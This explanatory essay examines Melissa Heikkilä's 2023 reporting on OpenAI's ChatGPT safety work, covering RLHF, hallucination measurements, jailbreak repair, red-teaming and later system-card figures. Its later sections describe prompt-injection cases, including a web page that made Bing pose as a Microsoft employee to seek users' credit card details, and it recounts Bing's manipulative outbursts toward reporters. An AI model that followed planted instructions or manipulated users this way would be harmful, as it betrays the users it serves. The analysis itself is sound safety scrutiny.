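# Melissa Heikkilä's reporting on how OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT safer and less biased

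## What Heikkilä's February 2023 article reported

*How OpenAI is trying to make ChatGPT safer and less biased* is a short article by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, which MIT Technology Review published on 21 February 2023. Heikkilä wrote it for The Algorithm, the magazine's newsletter on artificial intelligence, after interviewing two policy researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The chatbot was then less than three months old. Users had found that it made things up and that they could talk it into breaking its own rules, and American conservatives accused it of a left-wing slant. The researchers told her what OpenAI was doing about these problems.

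Heikkilä covered AI and how it is changing society for MIT Technology Review, according to her staff biography there. She joined the magazine in May 2022 after covering AI for Politico Europe. The Financial Times later hired her as its AI correspondent, according to the trade site Talking Biz News.

### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a language model, a neural network (software loosely inspired by the way neurons signal one another) that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by making such predictions repeatedly. Heikkilä's colleague Will Douglas Heaven described its origins in the same magazine that month, in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (Heaven, 2023). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. Its gains came mostly from scaling up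 existing techniques. GPT-3 learned largely from internet text and reproduced the prejudice and disinformation in it.

OpenAI builds its chatbots in two stages, as it explained in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a blog post published five days before Heikkilä's article. In pre-training, the model learns from billions of sentences to complete fragments such as "instead of turning left, she turned ___". It picks up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, along with some of the biases in those sentences. In fine-tuning, OpenAI narrows the model's behaviour with a much smaller set of data. Labellers, whom OpenAI also calls reviewers or trainers, make this data by hand, following the company's guidelines.

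Nobody can foresee everything users will type, so the guidelines cover only a few categories of request, and the model has to generalise from the labellers' examples. OpenAI compared the process to training a dog. Staff therefore cannot address the complaints in Heikkilä's article by editing a line of code. To change how ChatGPT answers political questions, for example, they have to change the data or the guidelines, train the model again and check the results.

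When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it explained that the labellers had first written whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative replies from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people are likely to prefer. OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. The method was nearly the same as for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had released in January 2022. Heaven, who saw a demonstration the day before ChatGPT's launch, reports that the company pitched it as an incremental update to InstructGPT.

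When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. Heikkilä was therefore asking about faults that the company had already disclosed, but that more people were running into by February.

### Bing, "woke" ChatGPT and OpenAI's reply

Much of the alarm that month concerned a different product. On 7 February Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine Bing, which included a chat mode built on OpenAI technology. A week later the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to it. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes how he asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people repress. The chatbot later produced messages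 declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. Roose conceded that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot beyond its usual kinds of conversation.

Partway through a friendly chat with Bing, a Washington Post reporter told the chatbot that he was a journalist. The replies then turned hostile, with text about feeling "betrayed and angry" and firm claims that the chatbot had emotions. The transcript is in the Post's *The new Bing told our reporter it 'can feel or think things'* (2023).

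Microsoft attributed the trouble to long conversations. *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to echo the user's tone. Microsoft then set a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, according to *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*.

The complaints about ChatGPT's politics had started earlier and had little to do with Bing. They spread after the conservative magazine National Review published *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, whose writer had asked ChatGPT for a story in which Donald Trump beats Joe Biden in the 2020 election. ChatGPT declined on the grounds that this had not happened, but then wrote a story in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump, which had not happened either. Other users posted their own examples. USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*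 (2023) described one in which the chatbot would not write a poem about Trump's good points but wrote an admiring one about Biden. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, called it "a serious concern".

The news site Semafor pointed out that the critics were making two separate charges. They said that OpenAI's staff had deliberately built in refusals on sensitive subjects, and that they had programmed the remaining answers to lean left. The screenshots could not settle either charge. People looking for bias had selected them, and although the paired requests show that ChatGPT treated similar prompts differently, they don't show how often.

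OpenAI replied on 16 February with the post about how AI systems should behave. The company promised to improve ChatGPT's default behaviour, let users customise it more and give the public more say over its rules. OpenAI also released part of the guidelines that its reviewers followed. Heikkilä's article dates the post to "last Friday", but it came out on the Thursday.

### What the two researchers told her

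Heikkilä began with the fuss over Bing and said that some of the journalists it had unnerved "should really know better than to anthropomorphize" a chatbot. She then turned to the conservatives' complaints and OpenAI's response. She interviewed Sandhini Agarwal and Lama Ahmad, both AI policy researchers at the company. Agarwal had been closely involved with the product and is named in the acknowledgments of OpenAI's launch post. OpenAI refused to discuss its relationship with Microsoft, so she could not ask what the two companies had done differently.

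The first of the article's five topics is how to get better answers. Heikkilä uses the term "hallucinating" for when a model makes things up, and says that ChatGPT, after months of use by millions of people, had not produced the kind of falsehoods that Bing had. She credits RLHF for this, though she describes the feedback as coming from users, while OpenAI says its own trainers did the ranking. Heikkilä adds that some experts believed Microsoft had skipped or rushed RLHF to launch Bing, and that Microsoft had neither confirmed nor denied this.

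Agarwal acknowledged that the people ranking answers might sometimes have been given only false ones and picked the least false. To make ChatGPT more reliable, OpenAI was cleaning up its dataset and removing examples in which the model had favored false answers.

Jailbreaks are prompts that people write to make a chatbot break its own rules. Agarwal said that OpenAI had gone through its entire database, picked out the prompts that had led to unwanted content and used them to improve the model. This method fixes weaknesses after users have found them. Heikkilä does not mention red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system so that its makers can find and fix its faults. OpenAI had referred to red-teaming in the post of 16 February as a way of getting outside views on its technology, so the article gives an incomplete picture of what the company was doing.

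Ahmad said OpenAI was considering asking the public what content it should ban outright, through surveys or citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to deliberate. She gave the example of nudity, which people may not find vulgar in art but may see differently when ChatGPT is used in a classroom.

The fourth topic did not appear in OpenAI's post. Agarwal acknowledged that the labellers OpenAI hires do not represent the wider world, and described an experimental effort, the "consensus project", to measure how far people agree about things the model has generated. People may feel more strongly, for example, about an answer to "are taxes good" than to "is the sky blue". The project seems intended to let OpenAI tell contested questions from settled ones by asking people instead of leaving the matter to its staff. Heikkilä does not report how many people were taking part, how OpenAI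 chose them or what it would do with the results.

Finally, the researchers expected chatbots to be customised. OpenAI hoped to train models that could represent different worldviews, so that people could get answers that matched their own politics. Agarwal called this an aspiration and warned of "a long, difficult journey".

### Heikkilä's own view

Heikkilä ended the article with her own opinion. She welcomed the plan to involve the public, because engineers in San Francisco "can't, and frankly shouldn't," decide what is acceptable for people in very different cultures and political systems. She was warier of customisation, and asked whether OpenAI would accept a chatbot that produced material for an extreme political ideology. She compared OpenAI with Meta, the owner of Facebook, which drew harsh criticism for allowing incitement to genocide in Myanmar on its platform, and predicted that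 OpenAI would discover how messy content moderation is.

OpenAI had already partly answered Heikkilä's question. It had written that customisation would mean allowing outputs that the company itself might strongly disagree with, that taking customisation to the extreme risked "sycophantic AIs" that amplify what people already believe, and that some limits would always remain. Heikkilä's point was that OpenAI had not said where those limits would be.

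The comparison with Meta holds only in part. Both companies have to draw lines for countries whose politics their staff may barely know, and doing that badly had terrible consequences in Myanmar. But Meta was policing what its users wrote, while ChatGPT's output comes from OpenAI's own model, so OpenAI has more control over the text and can less easily blame whoever typed the prompt. On the other hand, a chatbot's answer goes to one person unless that person passes it on, while a post on a social network can spread by itself.

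### The correction

Heikkilä's article originally attributed Bing's odd output to ChatGPT itself. MIT Technology Review then corrected it to attribute the output to similar AI language technology that Microsoft had customised for search, and added a note apologising for the error.

Many people made this mistake. In the Fortune article *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft*, for example, Mollman (2023) also described Bing as powered by ChatGPT. The mistake was avoidable, because Microsoft had announced at the launch two weeks earlier that Bing ran on a new OpenAI model, "more powerful than ChatGPT" and customised for search.

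The correction affects the article's reasoning because Heikkilä's case for RLHF depends on a contrast between the two products. If Bing had been ChatGPT with a search engine attached, both would have been trained with the same human feedback, which could hardly explain why Bing behaved so much worse. The correction removes that contradiction, but it also makes the comparison less controlled, since the products differed in the underlying model, the search results Bing drew on and whatever fine-tuning each had received. Any of these could have contributed to Bing's behavior, as could the journalists who spent hours provoking it.

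Three weeks later, when OpenAI unveiled GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of it all along, the technology news site GeekWire reported. "Similar" technology was therefore something of an understatement. The news fits Heikkilä's explanation reasonably well, because the newer and more capable model had behaved worse. The problem probably wasn't a lack of ability, and hurried fine-tuning remained a plausible cause. Microsoft's explanation, that long sessions threw the model off course, is also plausible. The two could both be true, and the article offers no evidence that would distinguish between them.

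### How she handled the evidence

Heikkilä attributes nearly all the claims about OpenAI's work to Agarwal, Ahmad or the company, and she does not vouch for them. Readers can see that they are getting OpenAI's account of itself, but they get very little to check it against. She quotes no outside researcher by name and cites no study of ChatGPT. Agarwal and Ahmad described what the company was doing or hoped to do, but gave no figures for how well it had worked. The only outside sources are unnamed experts cited on Microsoft's supposed haste, which she notes Microsoft had not confirmed.

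This is normal practice for a newsletter item based on one interview, and Heikkilä keeps her judgement to a marked paragraph at the end, which makes it easy to tell her opinion from the company's. The exception is the sentence about RLHF, where she states in her own voice, without a source, that human feedback had kept ChatGPT from producing falsehoods like Bing's. This is the article's only claim about whether a safety method worked, and it has the least support.

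## Human feedback and false answers

A year before Heikkilä credited human feedback with ChatGPT's relative reliability, OpenAI had measured the technique's effect on false answers in InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate predecessor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Agarwal co-authored, reports that InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, but more often in the same test than a version of InstructGPT that had not gone through RLHF.

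### How RLHF works

The team hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. These labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team used about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, gives the model examples of good answers but none of bad ones.

For about 33,000 other prompts, the labellers ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much a labeller would like the answer. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No person judges the answers in this last step, so the language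 model can pick up the reward model's mistakes.

Heikkilä credited users with the feedback. OpenAI's customers did supply about four fifths of the prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data, but labellers ranked the answers. This matters for accuracy because someone who asks about their own field may spot a wrong answer that a labeller, judging a reply to a stranger's question, might miss.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives the answer that the labeller preferred a score of r₁ and the other answer r₂, it is in effect predicting that a labeller will prefer the first with probability

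P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

and its loss, the penalty that training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln P

A ranking of four answers gives six pairs of answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt.

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards odd text that happens to score well, so the team added a brake. The model's reward for an answer was

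reward = r − 0.02 × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and q is the probability that the supervised model gives to it. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and training has made every token twice as likely. The deduction is then 0.02 × 100 × ln 2, or about 1.4. The brake keeps the model close to its starting point, whether or not its answers there were true.

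### Choosing the least false answer

The formula shows why Agarwal's caveat, that labellers may have only false answers to choose from, is serious. Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened (1889), the model offers 1890 and 1925, and the labeller prefers 1890. If the reward model gives these answers 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, P is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. The loss would have been about 1.31 if the labeller had preferred 1925, so the reward model is doing fairly well by this measure even though both answers are false.

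If we subtract 10 from both scores, they become −8.8 and −9.8, but the difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. The reward model can therefore learn from the comparison that one answer is better than the other, but not that both are bad. When the language model later writes "1890", it gets a higher reward than it would for "1925" and becomes more likely to repeat the error.

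The loss doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount, so before the reinforcement learning step Ouyang and colleagues shifted them to make the labellers' own written answers average zero. A score of zero then means an answer is about as good as a typical human-written one. But the scores measure overall quality, so a well-written false answer can still score above zero.

A comparison can give the reward model the information it was missing if one of the options is "1889" or "I don't know" and the labeller ranks it first. But labellers can only rank what the model has written, and a model is most likely to offer only false answers on the subjects it has learned least about. OpenAI's remedy of removing such examples stops the training from rewarding "1890" if somebody notices that the date is wrong, but it doesn't supply the right one.

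While producing the training data, InstructGPT's labellers were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed the order for the final tests because it said truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about. A labeller could therefore follow the training instructions and still prefer a full, useful answer with an invented detail to a thin but accurate one. Two labellers agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI usually had just one labeller judge each comparison. ChatGPT's labellers may have worked to different instructions, since Heikkilä lists factualness and truthfulness among the things they ranked.

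### What OpenAI measured

The paper's main figure for made-up content covers "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising an article, in which the answer should use only information in the prompt. Labellers marked whether each output contained anything not in the source. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. In MIT Technology Review, Heaven summarised the result as less misinformation and fewer mistakes overall.

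OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 blog post that announced InstructGPT, also gives results for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT (with RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content in closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

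On the first test, supervised fine-tuning produced all of the improvement, and RLHF then reversed part of it, more than doubling the rate. A reader could easily miss this because the paper's discussion compares InstructGPT only with GPT-3.

The data suggest some possible reasons. The answers that contractors wrote for the supervised stage averaged only about 43 tokens, and a model that has learned to be brief has less room to invent. In a separate test of toxic language, OpenAI's researchers suspected the supervised model of giving very short or degenerate answers. Closed-domain tasks also made up 27% of the supervised training prompts but 19% of the ranking prompts, and labellers put helpfulness first when ranking answers. OpenAI did not test any of these explanations. Labellers preferred the RLHF model's answers overall, despite the extra inventions.

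TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, gives the opposite result. The paper's appendix shows an even larger gain from RLHF on this test. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave answers both true and informative 25% of the time, compared with 27% for the supervised model and 69% for InstructGPT. But the smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size.

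A model can also score well on truth by declining to answer. The researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. One mid-sized RLHF model then gave true answers 93% of the time, but only 19% of its answers were both true and informative.

The paper's 41% for GPT-3 matches the blog post's 0.414, but its 21% for InstructGPT does not match the post's 0.172. Model size cannot explain the gap, because both documents pool the three sizes for this test. OpenAI trained two RLHF versions, and trained one of them on ordinary pre-training text as well to maintain its performance on other tasks. The paper and the post may give figures for different versions, but neither confirms this.

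The blog post's TruthfulQA scores, 0.224 and 0.413, are also hard to trace because they don't appear in the appendix's TruthfulQA results. Trained models graded the answers in the appendix, but the paper's main text refers to human evaluation, so the post may have used the human grades. The post says it combines results across model sizes, but its toxicity scores match the appendix's scores for the largest models alone. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding. If InstructGPT's true rate of invention was 21%, RLHF raised it by even more than the table implies.

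This complicates Heikkilä's explanation of Bing. A search chatbot that summarises web pages does something close to a closed-domain task. If Microsoft had given its model supervised fine-tuning but skipped RLHF, OpenAI's table suggests the model would have invented less in its summaries but had more trouble with popular misconceptions. The comparison is only suggestive because Bing ran on a much stronger model than GPT-3, but "RLHF prevents hallucination" is too simple a reading of OpenAI's results.

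Later research supports the more complicated picture. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual fine-tuning process, including reinforcement learning, fails to make models more accurate and often leads them to state more false facts. They traced part of the problem to training on unfamiliar information. In an experiment with short biographies, they fine-tuned a model on answers from another model that could look things up. Those answers were more accurate than the first model's own, but training on them made it less accurate, probably because it learned to state kinds of details it had no knowledge of.

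Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues also found, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, that supervised fine-tuning on new facts can increase errors about things the model had learned in pre-training. These findings don't contradict the low rate of 0.078 in OpenAI's table, because in a closed-domain task the facts are in the prompt and the model does not have to recall them.

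### Was ChatGPT more accurate than Bing?

Heikkilä had written a column about AI search a week before her article on OpenAI. MIT Technology Review's daily newsletter, *The Download*, summarised it under the heading "Why you shouldn't trust AI search engines". People had caught Bing giving wrong answers as soon as Microsoft let them try it, and a factual error in Google's advertisement for its chatbot Bard had wiped $100 billion off the company's market value. Heikkilä argued that language models have no knowledge of what their sentences mean, which makes it dangerous to combine them with search. That applies equally to ChatGPT, and she did not mention human feedback as a cure.

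Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, checked 15 of Bing's answers to news questions and found errors in seven. With so few questions, the underlying error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25% to 70%. He did not put the same questions to ChatGPT, which could not search the web at the time and would have struggled with recent news for that reason alone.

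Meanwhile, ChatGPT was making many things up. Fortune (2023) reported on 16 February that OpenAI was responding to complaints about inaccuracies in ChatGPT as well as criticism of the new search products. On 18 February, Fortune recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" in December and warned people not to rely on it for anything important. Users had found it citing articles that did not exist. In the best-known case, which came to light a few months after Heikkilä's article, two New York lawyers had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A federal judge fined them and their firm 5,000 dollars in June 2023.

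Heikkilä wrote that ChatGPT had not produced the kind of falsehoods that Bing had. This is defensible if she meant Bing's declarations of love and hostile outbursts, but as a claim about factual accuracy it is wrong or at least unproven. Invented references are also harder to notice than a chatbot telling a reporter to leave his wife, so ChatGPT's faults were bound to attract less attention.

### Whether Microsoft rushed

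In June 2023, a Wall Street Journal report on tensions between OpenAI and Microsoft made the suggestion that Microsoft had skipped or rushed RLHF more credible. OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against hurrying its technology into Bing without more training, but Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. The Journal's anonymous sources said OpenAI had expected that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time.

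Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a different impression in an interview with Wired, saying that Microsoft had not launched "Sydney", its internal name for the chatbot, on the day he first saw it with GPT-4 because "we had to do a lot of work to build a safety harness". The remark appeared in a news story reposted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. Nadella also suggested that the early trouble was part of the plan, since the company could not test every real-world prompt in the lab.

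The two accounts are compatible, because a company can build filters and other protections around a model and still release it before the model itself has had enough training. The dates also fit a hurried release. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on further training and safety work before launching it in March 2023, but Bing's chatbot came out in early February.

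"Rushed" therefore has reasonable support, though it comes from unnamed people in a dispute between business partners. "Skipped" lacks reasonable support. Outsiders who studied Microsoft's descriptions of the training noticed no mention of anything like RLHF, but a company may omit details from a public description for many reasons. It is also unclear from Nadella's remark and the reported warning which kind of training the model lacked.

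### Why models still guess

OpenAI returned to the subject in September 2025 with *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues. They argue that the errors begin in pre-training. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen them often enough cannot work them out and will make errors even if its training text contains none. Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a score but never lower it, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

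The authors propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, and should decline.

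The same reasoning applies to Agarwal's caveat, because labellers can avoid rewarding the least false answer if one of the options admits ignorance and they rank it first. But OpenAI had told InstructGPT's labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the researchers suspected that this had made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The model could also still accept false premises while hedging. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, while noting that no hard scientific evidence supported them.

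To measure how readily models guess, the testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", but it is not the share of all answers that are false. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on three of the other five has a rate of 60%. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60 has a rate of 10%, even though it has given twice as many false answers.

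For the same reason, comparing a rate of this kind with InstructGPT's 21% can't show whether models have improved. The InstructGPT figure counts inventions across all the closed-domain answers that labellers checked, in tasks where the model was given the relevant text. Artificial Analysis's rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly on a test of recall.

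## Jailbreaks, red-teaming and the limits of guardrails

Agarwal told Heikkilä in February 2023 that OpenAI dealt with jailbreaks by using the prompts that had led to unwanted content to improve the model. ChatGPT had learned most of its refusals through RLHF, from labellers who preferred them. A refusal learned this way is only a strong tendency, which the right wording can overcome.

### How the repair works

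Staff first have to find the attacks. They can search stored conversations, but they will find only output that they or their software recognise as unwanted. They then pair each prompt with the response the model should have given, usually a refusal, and train the model on these pairs. Finally, they test the model on the old attacks and on harmless requests that look similar, because refusing too much is also a failure.

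This retraining works best against attacks that OpenAI has already seen. If staff collect a thousand prompts that all rely on one trick, the retrained model will probably refuse those prompts and others like them. But a prompt that uses a different trick is unlike anything in the new data, and the model may respond to it as it did before. Nobody can prove that a chatbot is fixed for every possible input, as programmers often can with a bug in ordinary software, because nobody can list all the ways of wording a request.

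Testing can also mislead. If the same thousand prompts appear in both the training data and the test, a high score shows only that the model has learned those prompts. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, testers need attacks they kept out of training.

### What OpenAI's staff told Heaven

Ten days after Heikkilä's article, her colleague Heaven (2023) published *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, which draws on interviews with Agarwal and three others who had worked on the chatbot. One was Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, which works on making AI do what its users want. Leike said that everybody at OpenAI had tried to break ChatGPT before launch, and that outside groups had done the same. Heikkilä's February article does not mention this red-teaming.

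The exercise turned up unwanted outputs. But Agarwal said GPT-3.5 produced the same ones, and the team decided the standard it had set for earlier models was good enough. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safe than other models in "limited evaluations", so the company went ahead.

That standard compares one model with another but doesn't account for how many people will use each. GPT-3.5 had been available for almost a year, mainly to software developers, while tens of millions of people soon tried ChatGPT. A flaw that shows up once in 100,000 conversations might go unnoticed in GPT-3.5 but appear many times a day in ChatGPT. The decision is easier to understand because OpenAI thought it was releasing a research preview and did not expect a hit.

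After the launch, staff reviewed the worst examples that users had found. Some had gone viral on Twitter, and others came from people who contacted the company privately. Agarwal told Heaven that many were jailbreaks, and that OpenAI added these to its training and testing data.

OpenAI was also using adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacks another and the successful attacks go into ChatGPT's training data. This automates the search for weaknesses, so the company does not have to wait for users to find them. But ChatGPT learns to resist only the kinds of attack that the attacking chatbot can produce.

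Agarwal said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past ChatGPT's refusals, but also that users had to try convoluted methods. Both can be true because people can copy jailbreaks from web forums, even if inventing one may take ingenuity. Leike was very optimistic that adversarial training would make jailbreaking much harder, but said it was unclear whether the problems would "go away entirely". He thought the real safety problems were very difficult to foresee before release, so OpenAI was putting a lot of emphasis on watching how people used the system and reacting.

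### Heikkilä's April 2023 story

Heikkilä covered the subject again in *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*, published in MIT Technology Review on 3 April 2023. She described the same two methods, adversarial training and collecting jailbreaks, and called the effort "a never-ending battle" because a new jailbreak appeared for every fix. She cited no source for that judgement, but it was similar to what Agarwal and Leike had told Heaven.

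Heikkilä thought a bigger problem was coming. In late March OpenAI had announced that developers could connect ChatGPT to products that browse the internet, and start-ups were already building assistants that could book flights or manage a calendar. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, expected this to be "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy. Such assistants read web pages and emails written by strangers, who can plant text that the model treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Unlike a jailbreak, which users type to get round the company's rules, this attack targets the user, who may have done nothing except open a page.

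Two researchers had already used web pages to manipulate Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, left a harmless instruction for chatbots on his web page and later got a biography of himself that mentioned cows. Kai Greshake, a security researcher, built a page that made the chatbot pose as a Microsoft employee offering discounts and try to get the user's credit card details.

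Training a model to refuse forbidden content does little against prompt injection. A request to forward an email contains nothing objectionable, and an assistant should comply when its owner makes it. The model has to work out who is asking, which training on old jailbreaks doesn't teach it to do.

The third danger in the story, data poisoning, happens before a model is trained. For 60 dollars, Tramèr and colleagues bought web domains and filled them with images that ended up in large training datasets. They found no sign that anyone had done this maliciously.

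Narayanan told MIT Technology Review he was surprised that AI companies were taking a "whack-a-mole approach", and said they should do far more research to prevent attacks. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which used red-teaming and adversarial training to try to find weaknesses first. But Leike had described a strategy that relied heavily on reacting to problems, and the company was connecting ChatGPT to the web while it was still easy to jailbreak.

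Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, conceded that there was "no silver bullet at this point". Google and OpenAI declined to comment on how they were fixing the gaps.

Heikkilä's February article depended on two OpenAI employees. Her April story relies instead on four named researchers from outside the big AI companies, three of whom had carried out attacks themselves, and it covers OpenAI only through methods the company had already described. This makes the April story much stronger evidence that the weaknesses were real. It is weaker evidence of how common they were, because a successful demonstration doesn't show how often an attack works. Neither article gives figures on whether OpenAI's repairs were helping.

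### OpenAI's figures, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

Two days later, OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), which states that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The post doesn't give the underlying rates. GPT-4 would have answered nine out of 100 such requests if GPT-3.5 had answered 50, or about two if GPT-3.5 had answered ten. The post also doesn't mention jailbreaks or prompt injection, so the improvement may have been mainly in refusing people who asked openly. OpenAI did acknowledge "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and said it could not predict all the ways people would abuse its technology.

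In September 2023, OpenAI invited outside experts in many fields to join a standing Red Teaming Network. Ahmad and Agarwal, the two researchers Heikkilä had interviewed, later wrote a paper with two colleagues about how the company runs outside red-teaming.

By 2026 OpenAI was publishing much more detail in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models. It was also relying on several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the model's trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that look for dangerous content) and later detection of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes layering safeguards as a common strategy among developers to limit the damage if one fails.

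In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, though the comparison may overstate it. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it designed the attacks in its fixed set of jailbreaks to beat earlier models, which were therefore bound to score badly.

The same card describes a remedy for the problem of testing on old attacks. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. In another test, attackers that were also new to Astra could adapt to its answers over several turns. OpenAI reports that Astra outperformed earlier models here too, which is stronger evidence of general resistance than a high score on familiar jailbreaks. The company still reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that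 old vulnerabilities have not returned.

In the test with several turns, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. This is a sensible way to count, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent chance p of failing, the model would withstand n attempts with probability

pⁿ

If a model refuses each attempt with probability 0.915, the chance that it refuses ten in a row is about 41%. If the probability is 0.59, the chance is about 0.5%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures, and some requests may resist every approach. Even so, a refusal rate above 90% can leave a persistent attacker with good odds.

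OpenAI also reports progress on indirect prompt injection, the attack that worried Tramèr. In its tests, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means the share that got through fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, a later version of the method Heaven described in 2023, in which one chatbot attacks another.

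Most people who used ChatGPT that autumn did not get Astra, however. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI gave paying users GPT-6 Sol and free users the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Sol scored 97.13% for resistance to indirect prompt injection and Luna 95.80%, according to Bao's (2026) Chinese-language Wallstreetcn article, *OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks*. OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards too closely, but these are much nearer to the old figure than to Astra's. A paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in July 2026 argued that language models are fundamentally bad at telling who is giving them instructions, so full security may never be possible, according to Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*.

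New models are not always better at resisting jailbreaks than earlier ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and said it had adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for reporting this plainly and noted that the adjustment had only partly made up for the loss.

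### What outside testers found

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help get around the safety checks on orders of synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, earlier models had refused every request. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). However, it sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless before helping.

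SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the new version refused all the requests. This is the cycle Agarwal had described, except that outsiders found the fault before the public could use the model and the repair took about a week. The versions with all their safeguards on had refused every request from the start. But the perfect score after the repair comes from the same test that had exposed the fault, and requests of a different kind might still get through.

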